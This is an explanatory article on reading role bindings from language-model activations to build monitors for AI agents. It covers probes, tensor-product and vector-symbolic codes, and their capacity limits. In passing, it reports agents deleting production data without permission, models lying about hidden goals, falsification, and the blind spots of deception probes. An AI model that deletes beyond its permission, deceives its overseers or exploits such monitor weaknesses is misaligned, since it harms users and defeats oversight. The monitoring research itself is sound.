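# Reading who does what to whom from a language model's activations to monitor AI agents

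## What is a role binding, and why would a monitor of AI agents need one?

A role binding is the link between a participant in an event and the part that participant plays in it. "The model plans to deceive the user" has the same participants and the same act as "the user plans to deceive the model", but the role bindings differ. The difference matters for monitoring because the first sentence is a reason to stop the model, while the second is at most a reason to be wary of the user. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) introduced this pair in *A Bag of Concepts?* to show that a tool responds the same way to both sentences if it detects which concepts are active in a language model but not how they fit together.

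### AI agents, activations and probes

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an arrangement in which users set a goal in ordinary language and code connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a memory store. This lets the system plan and act with much less human oversight. The transcript of a run records the instructions, the model's reasoning and messages, and every tool call with its result. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) divides the transcript into steps, each made up of some reasoning, the tool call it leads to, and the tool's result.

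A person or a second model can read the transcript and look for trouble, and the leading monitors work this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues give two reasons to supplement this approach. Running a powerful model over every step is expensive, and such a monitor relies heavily on the AI agent's written reasoning being faithful, but training can make that reasoning unfaithful. Reading the text also can't settle every case. In their experiments, two models both deny having the same hidden goal, in transcripts with identical structure. One is telling the truth and the other is lying, so the difference between them is inside the models.

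A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small neural network that processes information within one position. Each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation, or about 330,000 numbers for every token.

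Most current language models work from left to right, so an activation can reflect only its own token and the ones before it. For example, the activation at "tiger" is identical in "the tiger punched" and "the tiger was punched", because the model has received the same input up to that word. No method can read the tiger's role from that activation, so a monitor has to use a later token.

The usual instrument is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations whose correct labels they know and fit a weight for each number, plus a constant. For an activation h, weights w and constant b, the probe computes

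p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and reads p as the probability that, say, the tiger is the one acting. The model itself stays as it was. A probe's accuracy means little without the score that guessing would earn. With two equally common roles that is 0.50, but if the tiger does the punching in 80% of the sentences, a probe that ignores everything except the word "tiger" already scores 0.80.

Asking a model who did what tests more than its grasp of the roles, as Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* The model must also understand the question, including words such as "agent", and it may reach a right answer through a shallow rule of thumb. A monitor has a further reason not to rely on asking, because an AI agent that hides a plan may also answer questions about it falsely.

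### Who acts, who is acted on, who is harmed

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2023) defines the agent as the participant who wilfully causes an event. It calls the participant the event affects most directly the "theme", though studies of language models mostly use "patient". A beneficiary is someone who benefits from the event, like the boss for whom an assistant books a hotel. The textbook uses "goal" for the destination of something that is transferred, including a recipient such as Cary in both "Doris gave the book to Cary" and "Doris gave Cary the book".

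These roles cut across grammar. A subject is a position in a sentence, while an agent is a part in an event, and the passive voice pulls the two apart, as the animals in the sentences of Denning and colleagues show:

| Sentence | Grammatical subject | Agent role | Patient role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | tiger | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | panther | tiger | panther |
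| The panther punched the tiger | panther | panther | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | tiger | panther | tiger |

Nouns such as "purchase" can carry roles too. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a company is the buyer whether it "bought the stock", others "sold the stock to" it, or the text mentions only "the stock purchase" by that company. Transcripts contain many such wordings ("cleanup of old backups complete"), often without naming the agent. A decoder that has learned only to treat the first noun as the agent would be of little use on them.

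According to Jurafsky and Martin, linguists have no agreed list of roles and no formal definition even of the agent. One approach treats agency as a matter of degree, so a participant fits the role better the more it wills the event, perceives it or causes a change in another participant. This is useful for monitoring AI agents, because a program that deletes a database can count as the agent of the deletion even if we haven't settled whether it has a will. In their review *Thematic roles*, Rissman and Majid (2019) found strong evidence that people represent agents and patients as abstract categories, but whether people do the same for other roles depends on the role. Recipients and beneficiaries may therefore be harder to decode than agents and patients.

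"Victim" is on none of these lists because the roles don't specify who was harmed. Suppose an AI agent deletes a scratch file that it made a minute earlier, then deletes a user's only backup. In both events the AI agent fills the agent role and a file fills the patient role, but only the second event has a victim, the user, who takes no part in the deletion and appears in the sentence only as the file's owner. When a doctor treats a lawyer, the lawyer fills the patient role but probably benefits. To find a victim, a monitor needs to identify the roles and then judge harm by considering whose file it was, whether another copy exists, and whether the owner agreed.

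Real accidents show why that judgement matters. PC Gamer reported that in April 2026 an AI agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine job in a test environment and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. This erased the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, though the hosting company helped resolve the incident. According to the founder's account in ACS, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, the AI agent had no permission to do this. "The AI agent deletes a volume" correctly describes the roles in this accident, but it also describes routine housekeeping.

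A September 2026 case is worse for a monitor that reads activations. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that an AI agent rebuilding a test environment mistook links to other locations for real folders, followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files. A probe can at best recover harm that the model represents, so if the model did not represent those files as live, its activations contained no harmful plan to find.

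### Why a sum of concepts loses the roles

Suppose that a model stored a sentence by adding up one vector per concept. Both sentences of the deception pair would then come out as

v(model) + v(user) + v(plan) + v(deceive)

because the order of addition makes no difference. The loss is total. A probe of any complexity receives the same input in both cases and has to give the same output.

This is the binding problem in its simplest form. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a network with separate features for colour and shape. When shown a red apple beside a green pear, it activates red, green, apple and pear, the same features it would activate for a green apple and a red pear. This is called the "superposition catastrophe", and Greff and colleagues trace the observation back to 1961. According to *A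 Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), the standard answer was to introduce a binding operation that makes the representation sensitive to structure. One such operation is the tensor product, which multiplies each participant's vector with a vector for its role before the results are added together.

The survey also lists the "problem of two", which is how to represent several instances of the same thing at once. It comes up constantly in transcripts, since they may involve two users or a dozen files, and the same participant may act in one event and be acted upon in the next.

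None of this proves that language models have this problem. They usually name the right participant when asked who treated whom, as the models that Dawlah and colleagues tested did, so the bindings must be available somewhere in the computation. We do not yet know where they are, what form they take, or whether a simple probe can extract them.

### Planned, quoted, hypothetical or refused

Even a perfect reading of the roles would not be enough to monitor intent. The event "the AI agent deletes the logs" may appear in a transcript because the model plans to do it, because the model has opened an email containing that instruction, because it is working out what would happen if it did, or because it has just declined. The concepts and roles are the same in all four cases, but only the first calls for an alarm about the model's own plan. So the monitor also has to recover the event's standing,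 meaning whether it is planned, instructed, hypothetical or declined.

Existing probes seem to do badly on that last item. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) stress-tested two published deception probes on examples that were all honest. In some, the model gave false answers as open sarcasm or as part of a "wrong answers only" game. In others, it translated a deceptive line or recited one as an actor rehearsing a scene. The probes often flagged these examples anyway. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained probes on pairs of contrasting instructions and concluded that such pairs capture an intent to deceive rather than particular content, since the choice of instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. However, they also report false positives. Both findings can hold,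 because a probe may respond to an instruction to deceive and also to a villain's lines in a play, which produces false alarms.

Inside a model, recognising a harmful request is also separate from deciding whether to carry it out. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the probe at layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.946. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet changing one later layer could reverse whether the model refused. An alarm based on the layer 16 probe would therefore go off for requests that the model was about to refuse.

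Training data for the missing distinction does exist, at least for written reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026) has one label for passages in which a model assesses what the user is after, and another for passages in which it weighs its own obligations before deciding whether to comply. Neither kind of passage is a plan. The labels also differ in role, since the first concerns the requester's conduct and the second concerns the model's. Hollinsworth and colleagues have the more modest aim of finding statements that the model believes to be false, rather than detecting intent. Their probes therefore leave out misleading truths and any scheme that does not involve a false statement.

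### Four standards of evidence

"The probe reads roles" can mean several things, and the evidence required rises with the ambition of the claim.

The lowest standard is that the role can be decoded, meaning that a probe separates agent from patient better than chance on sentences it has not seen. This result is meaningful only if the sentences are balanced, so that each participant acts as often as it is acted on, in both first and second position and in both active and passive sentences. Otherwise the probe may have learned word order instead of roles.

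The decoder also has to work for new entities and new wordings. A probe trained only on doctors and lawyers may have learned one direction for "doctor acts" and another for "lawyer acts", with nothing in common that would apply to a user and a database. Deployed AI agents will encounter participants that no training set contained, so a probe that doesn't transfer to new participants is useful only in laboratory experiments.

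A stronger claim is that the model uses what the probe decodes. Gupta and colleagues warn that probes may pick up statistical regularities in activations that the model doesn't use in its computation. Testing whether it does requires an intervention. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on "the tiger punched the panther" and on the reverse, copy the supposed role information from one run into the other, and ask the model who did the punching. If the answer flips, and copying unrelated information of the same size does not flip it, the model was relying on what they copied.

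The last standard is that the alarm must catch harmful transcripts while keeping its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set it off, low enough for its operators to tolerate. A high AUROC does not guarantee this. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. When it was set at 1%, the probe caught 18.9%.

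An alarm can meet this last standard even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Gupta and colleagues, who sort evidence into behavioural, functional and causal levels, also allow for this. They say that the level needed depends on the claim, that the levels need not come in sequence, and that a feature that fails to steer a model may still be good for detection. But an alarm that relies on something merely correlated with the plan may fail when the setting changes, and an AI agent's setting changes with every task. For safety arguments that must hold across such changes, Gupta and colleagues ask for causal evidence.

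## How can one vector record who did what to whom?

The tensor product representation (TPR) is the standard way to record roles in a vector, and it works by multiplying each participant by its role. Smolensky developed it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), partly in answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks were fundamentally inadequate for representing structures such as sentences.

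### Multiplying participants by roles

The method begins with a list of role bindings. "The doctor treated the nurse" binds the doctor to the agent role and the nurse to the patient role, and the two people are the "fillers" of those roles. (The verb can fill a role of its own, which the example leaves out.) Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a grid containing every product of a number in f with a number in r. Adding up the grids gives the code for the sentence:

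M = f_doctor ⊗ r_agent + f_nurse ⊗ r_patient

Vectors of two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let f_doctor = (1, 2), f_nurse = (3, 1), r_agent = (1, 0) and r_patient = (1, 1). The grid for the doctor as agent has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the one for the nurse as patient has the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). Swapping the fillers gives the code for the reverse sentence.

| | The doctor treated the nurse | The nurse treated the doctor |
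|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the fillers | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| M, top row | (4, 3) | (4, 1) |
| M, bottom row | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Filler of the agent role | (1, 2), the doctor | (3, 1), the nurse |
| Filler of the patient role | (3, 1), the nurse | (1, 2), the doctor |

The plain sum is the same for both sentences, but the grids differ. The last two rows come from unbinding, which recovers a filler from M given its role. Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector u, whose dot product with its own role vector is 1 and with every other role vector is 0. (A dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results.) Multiplying M by the agent's unbinding vector leaves only the agent:

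M u_agent = f_doctor (r_agent · u_agent) + f_nurse (r_patient · u_agent) = f_doctor

In the example, u_agent is (1, −1). Multiplying M by u_agent gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is the doctor's vector.

Multiplying M by the role vector r_agent = (1, 0) instead of its unbinding vector returns (4, 3), the uninformative plain sum, because the nurse's vector is added at full strength. This noise from other stored bindings is called crosstalk. Smolensky showed that for role vectors of length one, crosstalk is as large as the cosine of the angle between the two roles. It is zero when the roles are at right angles and severe when they are similar, as the vectors for recipient and beneficiary might well be.

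Unbinding recovers each filler exactly only if the role vectors are linearly independent and each role has one filler. Ten roles therefore need role vectors of at least ten numbers. In "the doctor and the pilot treated the nurse", the doctor and the pilot both fill the agent role, so unbinding that role returns the sum of their vectors.

If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the TPR M is just a matrix with the two fillers as its columns.

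One could also avoid multiplication by assigning an unrelated vector to every combination, such as "doctor as agent" and "doctor as patient". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this would take far too many vectors and would not capture how the combinations are related. It would also rule out transfer to new entities. Tensor products allow transfer in principle, because the code for every agent uses the same r_agent, but not every decoder can exploit this.

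### What a linear decoder can and cannot read

Unbinding only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the grid, so a linear probe can learn to do it, as Zhang and McCoy point out. They model an activation as a linear transformation of M plus a constant. If that transformation loses no information, the probe's weights can account for it, and everything below still holds.

To keep the algebra short, suppose that all filler vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and likewise all role vectors. Each vector then serves as its own unbinding vector. Consider a probe with the weights

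W = f_doctor ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

The probe scores 1 when the doctor treats the nurse and −1 when the nurse treats the doctor, so it reads the doctor's role correctly. But it carries no information about the other participants' roles. It scores 0 for both "the pilot treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the pilot", because the pilot's and nurse's vectors are at right angles to the doctor's.

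Real filler vectors are not all at right angles, which can make such a probe look more general than it is. If the dot product of "surgeon" and "doctor" is 0.8, the doctor probe will score 0.8 for a surgeon who treats a pilot, even though its training data included no surgeons. A test of transfer should therefore include participants unlike those in training. Similarity between the two participants in a sentence weakens the signal. If the dot product of "nurse" and "doctor" is 0.8, the score for "the doctor treated the nurse" falls from 1 to 0.2.

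Adding up the weights for every known participant doesn't help. The weights (f_doctor + f_nurse + f_pilot) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient) give 1 for whoever acts and −1 for the other participant, so every sentence about two of these people scores 0.

Fixed weights are good enough when the participants are fixed too. With the weights f_model ⊗ r_agent + f_user ⊗ r_patient, "The model deceives the user" scores 2, "the model deceives the auditor" scores 1, and "the user deceives the model" scores 0, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the first sentence. This is useful for monitoring because the participant of most interest is always the model itself. But if a transcript calls the user "the customer" or "Anna", and the filler vector changes with the wording, the score drops towards 1 and the monitor may miss the deception.

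Rules that compare two participants are beyond any linear probe. Smolensky notes that the codes for the letter strings ax, bx, ay and by are always linearly dependent, whatever vectors represent the bindings, because ax and by contain between them the same bindings as bx and ay. The same is true of events. Suppose that Anna and Ben may delete their own files but not each other's, and that the code binds one person to the agent role and one to the role of owner. Then

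M(Anna deletes Anna's) + M(Ben deletes Ben's) = M(Anna deletes Ben's) + M(Ben deletes Anna's)

A linear probe's scores must add up in the same way. If both permitted deletions score below the threshold, so does at least one of the forbidden ones. To determine whether the person deleting a file owns it, a monitor has to recover both fillers, the deleter and the owner, and compare them.

### Supplying the participant

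To read the role of any participant at all, the decoder must receive that participant's vector as a second input. Call it x. The score

s(x, M) = x · M (r_agent − r_patient)

is 1 if x is the agent and −1 if x is the patient, whether x stands for the doctor, the pilot or somebody new. Such a decoder is called bilinear, because its score is linear in the activation for a given x, and linear in x for a given activation. The only thing it has to learn is the direction r_agent − r_patient, which is the same for every participant.

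This works because the tensor product treats fillers and roles symmetrically, so Smolensky's unbinding can also recover roles from fillers. Multiplying M by a filler returns the vector of its role, or the sum of the role vectors if it has several. For "the doctor treated herself", the result is r_agent + r_patient, so s is 0, the same as if the doctor were absent. A practical decoder should therefore score the agent and patient roles separately.

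The participant's vector has to multiply the activation. Merely appending it to the activation and training a linear probe on the longer list will fail, because the score is then one number that depends on the participant plus another that depends on the sentence. With M₁ for "the doctor treated the nurse" and M₂ for the reverse, it would follow that

s(doctor, M₁) + s(nurse, M₂) = s(nurse, M₁) + s(doctor, M₂)

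Both scores on the left should be positive, since in each case the named person acts, and both on the right should be negative.

A bilinear decoder needs an x that matches how the model encodes the participant inside the product, and the theory doesn't specify how to find one. The decoder may also need many weights. Connecting every number in a 5,120-number filler vector to every number in a 5,120-number activation takes about 26 million weights, so a decoder trained on short lists of sentences would need a much more restricted form.

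Products are needed only where a single vector carries several bindings. A model could add r_patient to the activation at the word "nurse" itself. That activation would then hold only one participant, so a plain sum would be unambiguous, and one linear probe for r_agent − r_patient would work for every participant. But a vector can easily end up carrying several bindings. When a role becomes clear only after the noun, as the tiger's does, a later token has to carry it, perhaps alongside the roles of other participants.

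### Several events in one vector

Transcripts describe many events, and a single grid of fillers and roles cannot record which fillers belong to the same event. Suppose the doctor treated the nurse and the pilot treated the chef. If we add the grids for these two events, unbinding the agent role returns f_doctor + f_pilot. The summed grid would be the same if the doctor had treated the chef and the pilot had treated the nurse.

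The remedy is a third factor, a vector e for each event:

T = (f_doctor ⊗ r_agent + f_nurse ⊗ r_patient) ⊗ e₁ + (f_pilot ⊗ r_agent + f_chef ⊗ r_patient) ⊗ e₂

T is a three-dimensional block of numbers. Multiplying it by the unbinding vector for e₁ gives the grid for the first event, which a decoder can read as before. But the decoder now needs the activation, the participant and the event as inputs.

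The verb could serve as the event vector. Smolensky interprets an early neural network model of sentences this way, treating roles such as "loves-agent" and "loves-patient" as products of a verb and a general role. This works unless the same verb occurs twice, as it does here and as "delete" might in a transcript. Another option is to multiply the verb and its participants together, as in treat ⊗ f_doctor ⊗ f_nurse, and let each factor's position indicate its role. These products distinguish the two treatments without an event vector. However, each additional participant, such as a recipient, adds a factor, and finding the doctor's role means trying each position in turn.

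The size of the code is the product of the lengths of the vectors it combines. If each filler vector has 100 numbers, each role vector 10 and each event vector 5, T has 5,000 entries, almost as many as the 5,120 numbers in an activation of Qwen3.6-27B. If all three kinds of vector have the same length n, a code for one event takes n² numbers and a code for several takes n³, which is 10,000 and 1,000,000 when n = 100.

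Tensor products grow even larger when events are nested. In "the auditor reported that the model deceived the user", one event fills a role in another, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size again. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason. He coined the term vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) for a family of codes that bind vectors without making them longer.

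### Codes that keep the length fixed

*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* suggests thinking of these codes as tensor products squeezed into fewer dimensions. They all add up their bindings, as a TPR does, but they bind in different ways:

| Code | Binding filler f to role r | Numbers per binding | Recovering f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Take every product of a number in f with a number in r | n² | Multiply by the role's unbinding vector |
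| Circular convolution | Take the same products and add them up in n groups | n | Convolve with a reordered r |
| Elementwise multiplication | Multiply matching numbers of f and r | n | Multiply by r again |
| Permutation | Shuffle the numbers of f in an order specific to the role | n | Undo the shuffle |

The three shorter codes cannot exactly unbind arbitrary fillers, because two fillers of n numbers each contain 2n unknowns and the code has only n numbers. Unbinding instead returns the right filler plus crosstalk. The usual fix is a clean-up memory, which stores a list of known vectors and returns the one most similar to the noisy result. This suits a system with a fixed vocabulary, but a monitor that relies on it can never identify a participant missing from the list. A bilinear decoder can still score a new participant if somebody supplies its vector.

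**Circular convolution** comes from Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*. The bound vector z has the entries

z_j = f_0 r_j + f_1 r_(j−1) + … + f_(n−1) r_(j−n+1)

where the subscripts of r wrap around. With three numbers, for example, z_0 = f_0 r_0 + f_1 r_2 + f_2 r_1. In the grid of products, these sums run along diagonals that continue on the opposite side. To unbind, the decoder keeps the first number of r in place, reverses the order of the rest, and convolves the result with z. If the numbers in r are random, with mean zero and variance 1/n, convolving r with its reordered copy gives roughly (1, 0, 0, …). That vector plays the part of the number 1 in convolution, so the filler returns with some noise.

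An exact inverse usually exists, but Plate found that it is often worse than the reordered copy when z holds other bindings too, because it tends to amplify whatever else is in z. Some vectors are constructed so that their reordered copy is their exact inverse, which avoids this amplification, but the crosstalk from other bindings remains.

Plate also ran a simulation that closely resembles role decoding. It encoded sentences such as "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" as vectors of 512 numbers, with separate agent and object roles for each verb. The dot product of these two sentences' vectors was 0.33, compared with about 1 for a sentence with itself. When Plate queried "John saw the fish" with John's vector to find his role, the agent role of seeing scored highest at 0.60, and the runners-up were also agent roles. In "John saw Mark", the right role scored 0.66, but an object role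 scored 0.45. John's and Mark's vectors share the features of a person, so querying with John's vector partly retrieves Mark's role. Many harmful events in transcripts also involve two similar participants, such as two users or two AI agents.

Nesting one event inside another weakened the signal further. Plate extracted the eater from the vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" without first cleaning up the inner event. Mark scored 0.27, barely ahead of two people who were not in the sentence, who scored 0.23 and 0.22. Cleaning up at each step gives stronger results, but the inner event must already be in the memory.

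Convolution also ignores order, so f convolved with r is the same as r convolved with f. When nested events use the same roles at each level, this makes "the agent of the object" indistinguishable from "the object of the agent". The tensor product avoids this problem because it keeps its factors in separate dimensions. For convolution, Plate suggests using different role vectors for each verb, which helps unless an event contains another of the same kind. He also suggests shuffling the two inputs differently before convolving them.

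**Elementwise multiplication** keeps only the diagonal of the grid. Gayler (1998), in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*, proposed a binding operator of this kind because it is simple and efficient. If every number is 1 or −1, a role vector multiplied by itself gives all ones, so multiplying by the role again undoes the binding. For example, binding the filler (1, 1, −1, −1) to the role (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying that by the role restores the filler. This doesn't work for other numbers, because their squares are not 1.

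The same property causes trouble with reported speech. Suppose the auditor reports that the user says the model lied. The lie is the content of the user's statement, which is itself the content of the auditor's report, so the lie is multiplied by r_content twice. The two multiplications cancel out, leaving the lie in the code as if nobody had reported it. This makes the code badly suited to a monitor that must tell a plan from a quotation. To prevent this cancellation, Gayler added a shuffle that protects, or "quotes", a vector before further binding.

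Gayler also keeps several events apart without extra dimensions by multiplying all of an event's bindings by an identity vector, which is made by shuffling the event's own contents. Two identical events still get identical codes, so an AI agent that sends the same email twice would leave a doubled vector rather than two distinct records. Reading such a code also requires more information. According to the survey, recovering one factor of a product is easy if all the others are known, but if none are, the simplest search grows exponentially with the number of factors.

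**Permutation** represents each role as a shuffle of the filler's numbers. For example, the agent's numbers could stay in place while the patient's move one position along, so that (3, 1, 5) becomes (5, 3, 1). Undoing the shuffle recovers a single filler exactly, whatever its numbers are, and crosstalk arises only when other bindings are added. But because the role is an operation instead of a vector, a decoder can't find it by multiplying by the filler and has to try each role's shuffle in turn. Roles also can't easily resemble each other, as recipient and beneficiary could in a tensor product, although partial shuffles preserve some similarity. Nested roles remain distinct if the order of the shuffles changes the result, which is usually true of arbitrary shuffles but not of moving the numbers along by fixed amounts.

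Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, include a more general code in which each role is a matrix that multiplies the filler, and there too the order of binding matters. Once the role is fixed, the other codes take this form as well. Convolving with a role, multiplying by it element by element and shuffling are all matrix multiplications, and so is taking a tensor product if we write the grid out as one long vector. "The doctor treated the nurse" therefore always has the form

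z = B_agent f_doctor + B_patient f_nurse

and x · Cz, with a suitable matrix C, is a bilinear score for the role of any supplied participant x. Researchers can train C on examples without knowing which of these codes a model uses, if it uses any of them. How reliable the score is depends on how much crosstalk the code produces.

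## How many bindings can one vector hold?

A vector of 5,120 numbers can hold about 140 bindings if the vectors behind them are random and we accept a 1% error rate from a decoder choosing among 1,000 known fillers. The limit comes from crosstalk between the bindings.

### The crosstalk limit

From here on, d is the length of the vector and n is the number of bindings in it. The derivation is shortest for elementwise multiplication of 1s and −1s, which stores

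z = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₙrₙ

Multiplying z by r₁ gives

r₁z = f₁ + (r₁f₂r₂ + … + r₁fₙrₙ)

The n − 1 terms in brackets are the crosstalk. If all the vectors are random, each term is also a random string of 1s and −1s.

The decoder now takes the dot product of the result with each of the M fillers in its codebook and divides by d. The right filler, f₁, scores 1 plus noise. Each crosstalk term contributes an average of d random signs, which has mean zero and variance 1/d, so the noise has variance (n − 1)/d, or roughly n/d. A wrong filler scores 0 plus noise of variance n/d. When d is large, both scores are close to normally distributed.

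The gap between the right filler's score and one wrong filler's score therefore has mean 1 and variance 2n/d. The wrong filler wins with probability Q(√(d/2n)), where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The codebook contains M − 1 wrong fillers, and the chance that at least one of them wins is no larger than the sum of their separate chances:

error ≤ (M − 1) · Q(√(d/2n))

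This bound counts some mistakes several times, because several wrong fillers can overtake the right one at once. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, give a formula without the double counting:

accuracy = ∫ φ(h) · [Φ(h + s)]^(M−1) dh, with s = √(d/n)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from it falls below x. The variable h is the noise in the right filler's score, measured in standard deviations. For a given h, the bracket is the chance that one wrong filler scores below the right one, and raising it to the power M − 1 gives the chance that all M − 1 wrong fillers do. The integral averages this over h. With more than two fillers, the integral has to be evaluated by computer.

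The formula depends only on d/n and M, so the other details of the code don't affect its result. To check this, Frady and colleagues simulated elementwise multiplication, circular convolution and binding by random matrices, and the same curve fitted the results for all three.

### A plan of ten events

An activation in Qwen3.6-27B has length d = 5,120. With M = 1,000 fillers and an error of 1%, each wrong filler may win with a probability of at most 0.01/999, or about 0.00001. This requires √(d/2n) to be at least 4.265, so d/2n must be at least 18.19. That limits n to 5,120/36.38, or 140.7, so the bound allows 140 bindings. The full formula allows about 155.

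The number of bindings grows in proportion to d but depends only weakly on the size of the codebook. With a million fillers the bound still allows 81 bindings, and with two it allows 473. A rougher approximation by Frady and colleagues makes the pattern explicit. For an error of ε, it gives

n ≈ d / (4 ln((M − 1)/2ε))

or 118 bindings in this example.

Suppose an AI agent's plan has ten events, each with an action, an agent, a patient and a recipient. That makes 40 bindings, each multiplied by a vector for its event to keep the events apart. The error bound for reading one filler is then 6 × 10⁻¹³, and about 1,460 dimensions would be enough for an error of 1%. Crosstalk alone therefore doesn't stop a model from holding such a plan in a single activation.

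Reading the plan gets harder if some roles are empty, as the recipient often is. The decoder can't just pick the filler with the highest score, because some filler has the highest score even when the role is empty. It also has to reject fillers that score below a threshold, a task Frady and colleagues analyse separately as detection. With 140 bindings and a threshold of 0.5, their formula implies that noise would push at least one of the 1,000 fillers over the threshold for 71% of empty roles. Cutting that to 1% at the same threshold limits the vector to 70 bindings. A higher threshold allows more bindings, but the decoder then misses more of the fillers that are present. False fillers are still rare in the ten-event plan, appearing in fewer than one in 100,000 empty roles.

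### Other codes and other tasks

*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves bounds on how many dimensions are enough for several codes and tasks. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of dimensions needed grows but not whether 5,120 is enough. In the table, δ is the permitted chance of failure and ε is the permitted error of an estimate.

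| Code | Task | Dimensions grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise multiplication, plain sums | Estimate the number of bindings in a vector | log³(n/εδ) / ε² |
| Elementwise multiplication, plain sums | Count exactly how many items two sets of n share | n² log(1/δ) |
| Elementwise multiplication, sums rounded to 1 or −1 | Check whether a role has a particular filler | n log(M/δ) |
| Elementwise multiplication, sums rounded to 1 or −1 | Check whether an item is in a particular set, in a sequence of L sets | nL log(LM/δ) |
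| Sparse binary vectors | Estimate how many items two sets of about n share | n² log(1/δ) / ε² |

In the row for checking a role's filler, the number of dimensions needed grows in the same way as the limit derived above. Comparing whole sets takes many more dimensions. Under these bounds, a monitor counting the events two plans share would need four times the dimensions for plans twice as long.

Rounding is also risky if repeated. Clarkson and colleagues show that when a code adds vectors one at a time and rounds each entry to 1 or −1 after every addition, the signal from the earliest vector halves at each step. After ten vectors, the result matches the earliest in 50.1% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. The residual stream adds without this rounding, so the results for plain sums are the closer comparison.

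Schlegel and colleagues measured capacity instead of bounding it. They drew role and filler vectors from a list of 1,000 random vectors, bound them in pairs, added the pairs, and tried to recover every vector. The table gives the number of dimensions each code needed for 99% accuracy with 15 bound pairs and with 15 vectors added without binding. An eleventh code has no unbinding operation, so they could not include it in this test.

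| Code | 15 single vectors | 15 bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complex numbers, binding adds their angles | 330 | 340 |
| Sparse binary, shifts within segments | 320 | 410 |
| Elementwise multiplication, plain sums | 470 | 490 |
| Circular convolution | 510 | 520 |
| Matrix built from the role vector | 510 | 550 |
| Random matrix for each role | 510 | 570 |
| Sparse binary, shifts of the whole vector | 320 | 570 |
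| Elementwise multiplication, sums cut off at 1 and −1 | 640 | 620 |
| Binary, exclusive-or, majority vote | 750 | 750 |
| Elementwise multiplication, sums rounded to 1 or −1 | 790 | 780 |

The full accuracy formula predicts that 15 bindings need about 490 dimensions. This matches the requirement for elementwise multiplication with plain sums and is close to that for circular convolution. For most of the codes, binding requires few extra dimensions, so the limit comes from adding the pairs together. If the requirement keeps growing in proportion to the number of pairs, 5,120 dimensions would hold about 157 pairs with plain sums and 98 with rounded sums, though the experiments stopped at 1,156 dimensions.

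Published capacities can differ several-fold just because they are based on different standards for success. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (Mirus, Stewart and Conradt, 2020) reports that a vector of 1,024 numbers holds about 200 items, while the error bound above gives 28. But the paper requires only that most of the stored items score above a threshold of two standard deviations. With a threshold of three, its figure falls to 100. Neither threshold is strict enough for a decoder that has to pick one filler out of 1,000.

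### Better decoders and exact recovery

The limit of 140 depends on the decoder as well as the vector. Picking one of 1,000 fillers takes about 10 bits, so 140 bindings amount to 0.27 bits per dimension. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) found that such a readout can extract at most about half a bit per dimension. Reaching that maximum requires storing more bindings and accepting more errors. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) compared ten decoders on vectors of 500 numbers. The best extracted 1.26 bits per dimension with larger codebooks and 1.40 with smaller ones.

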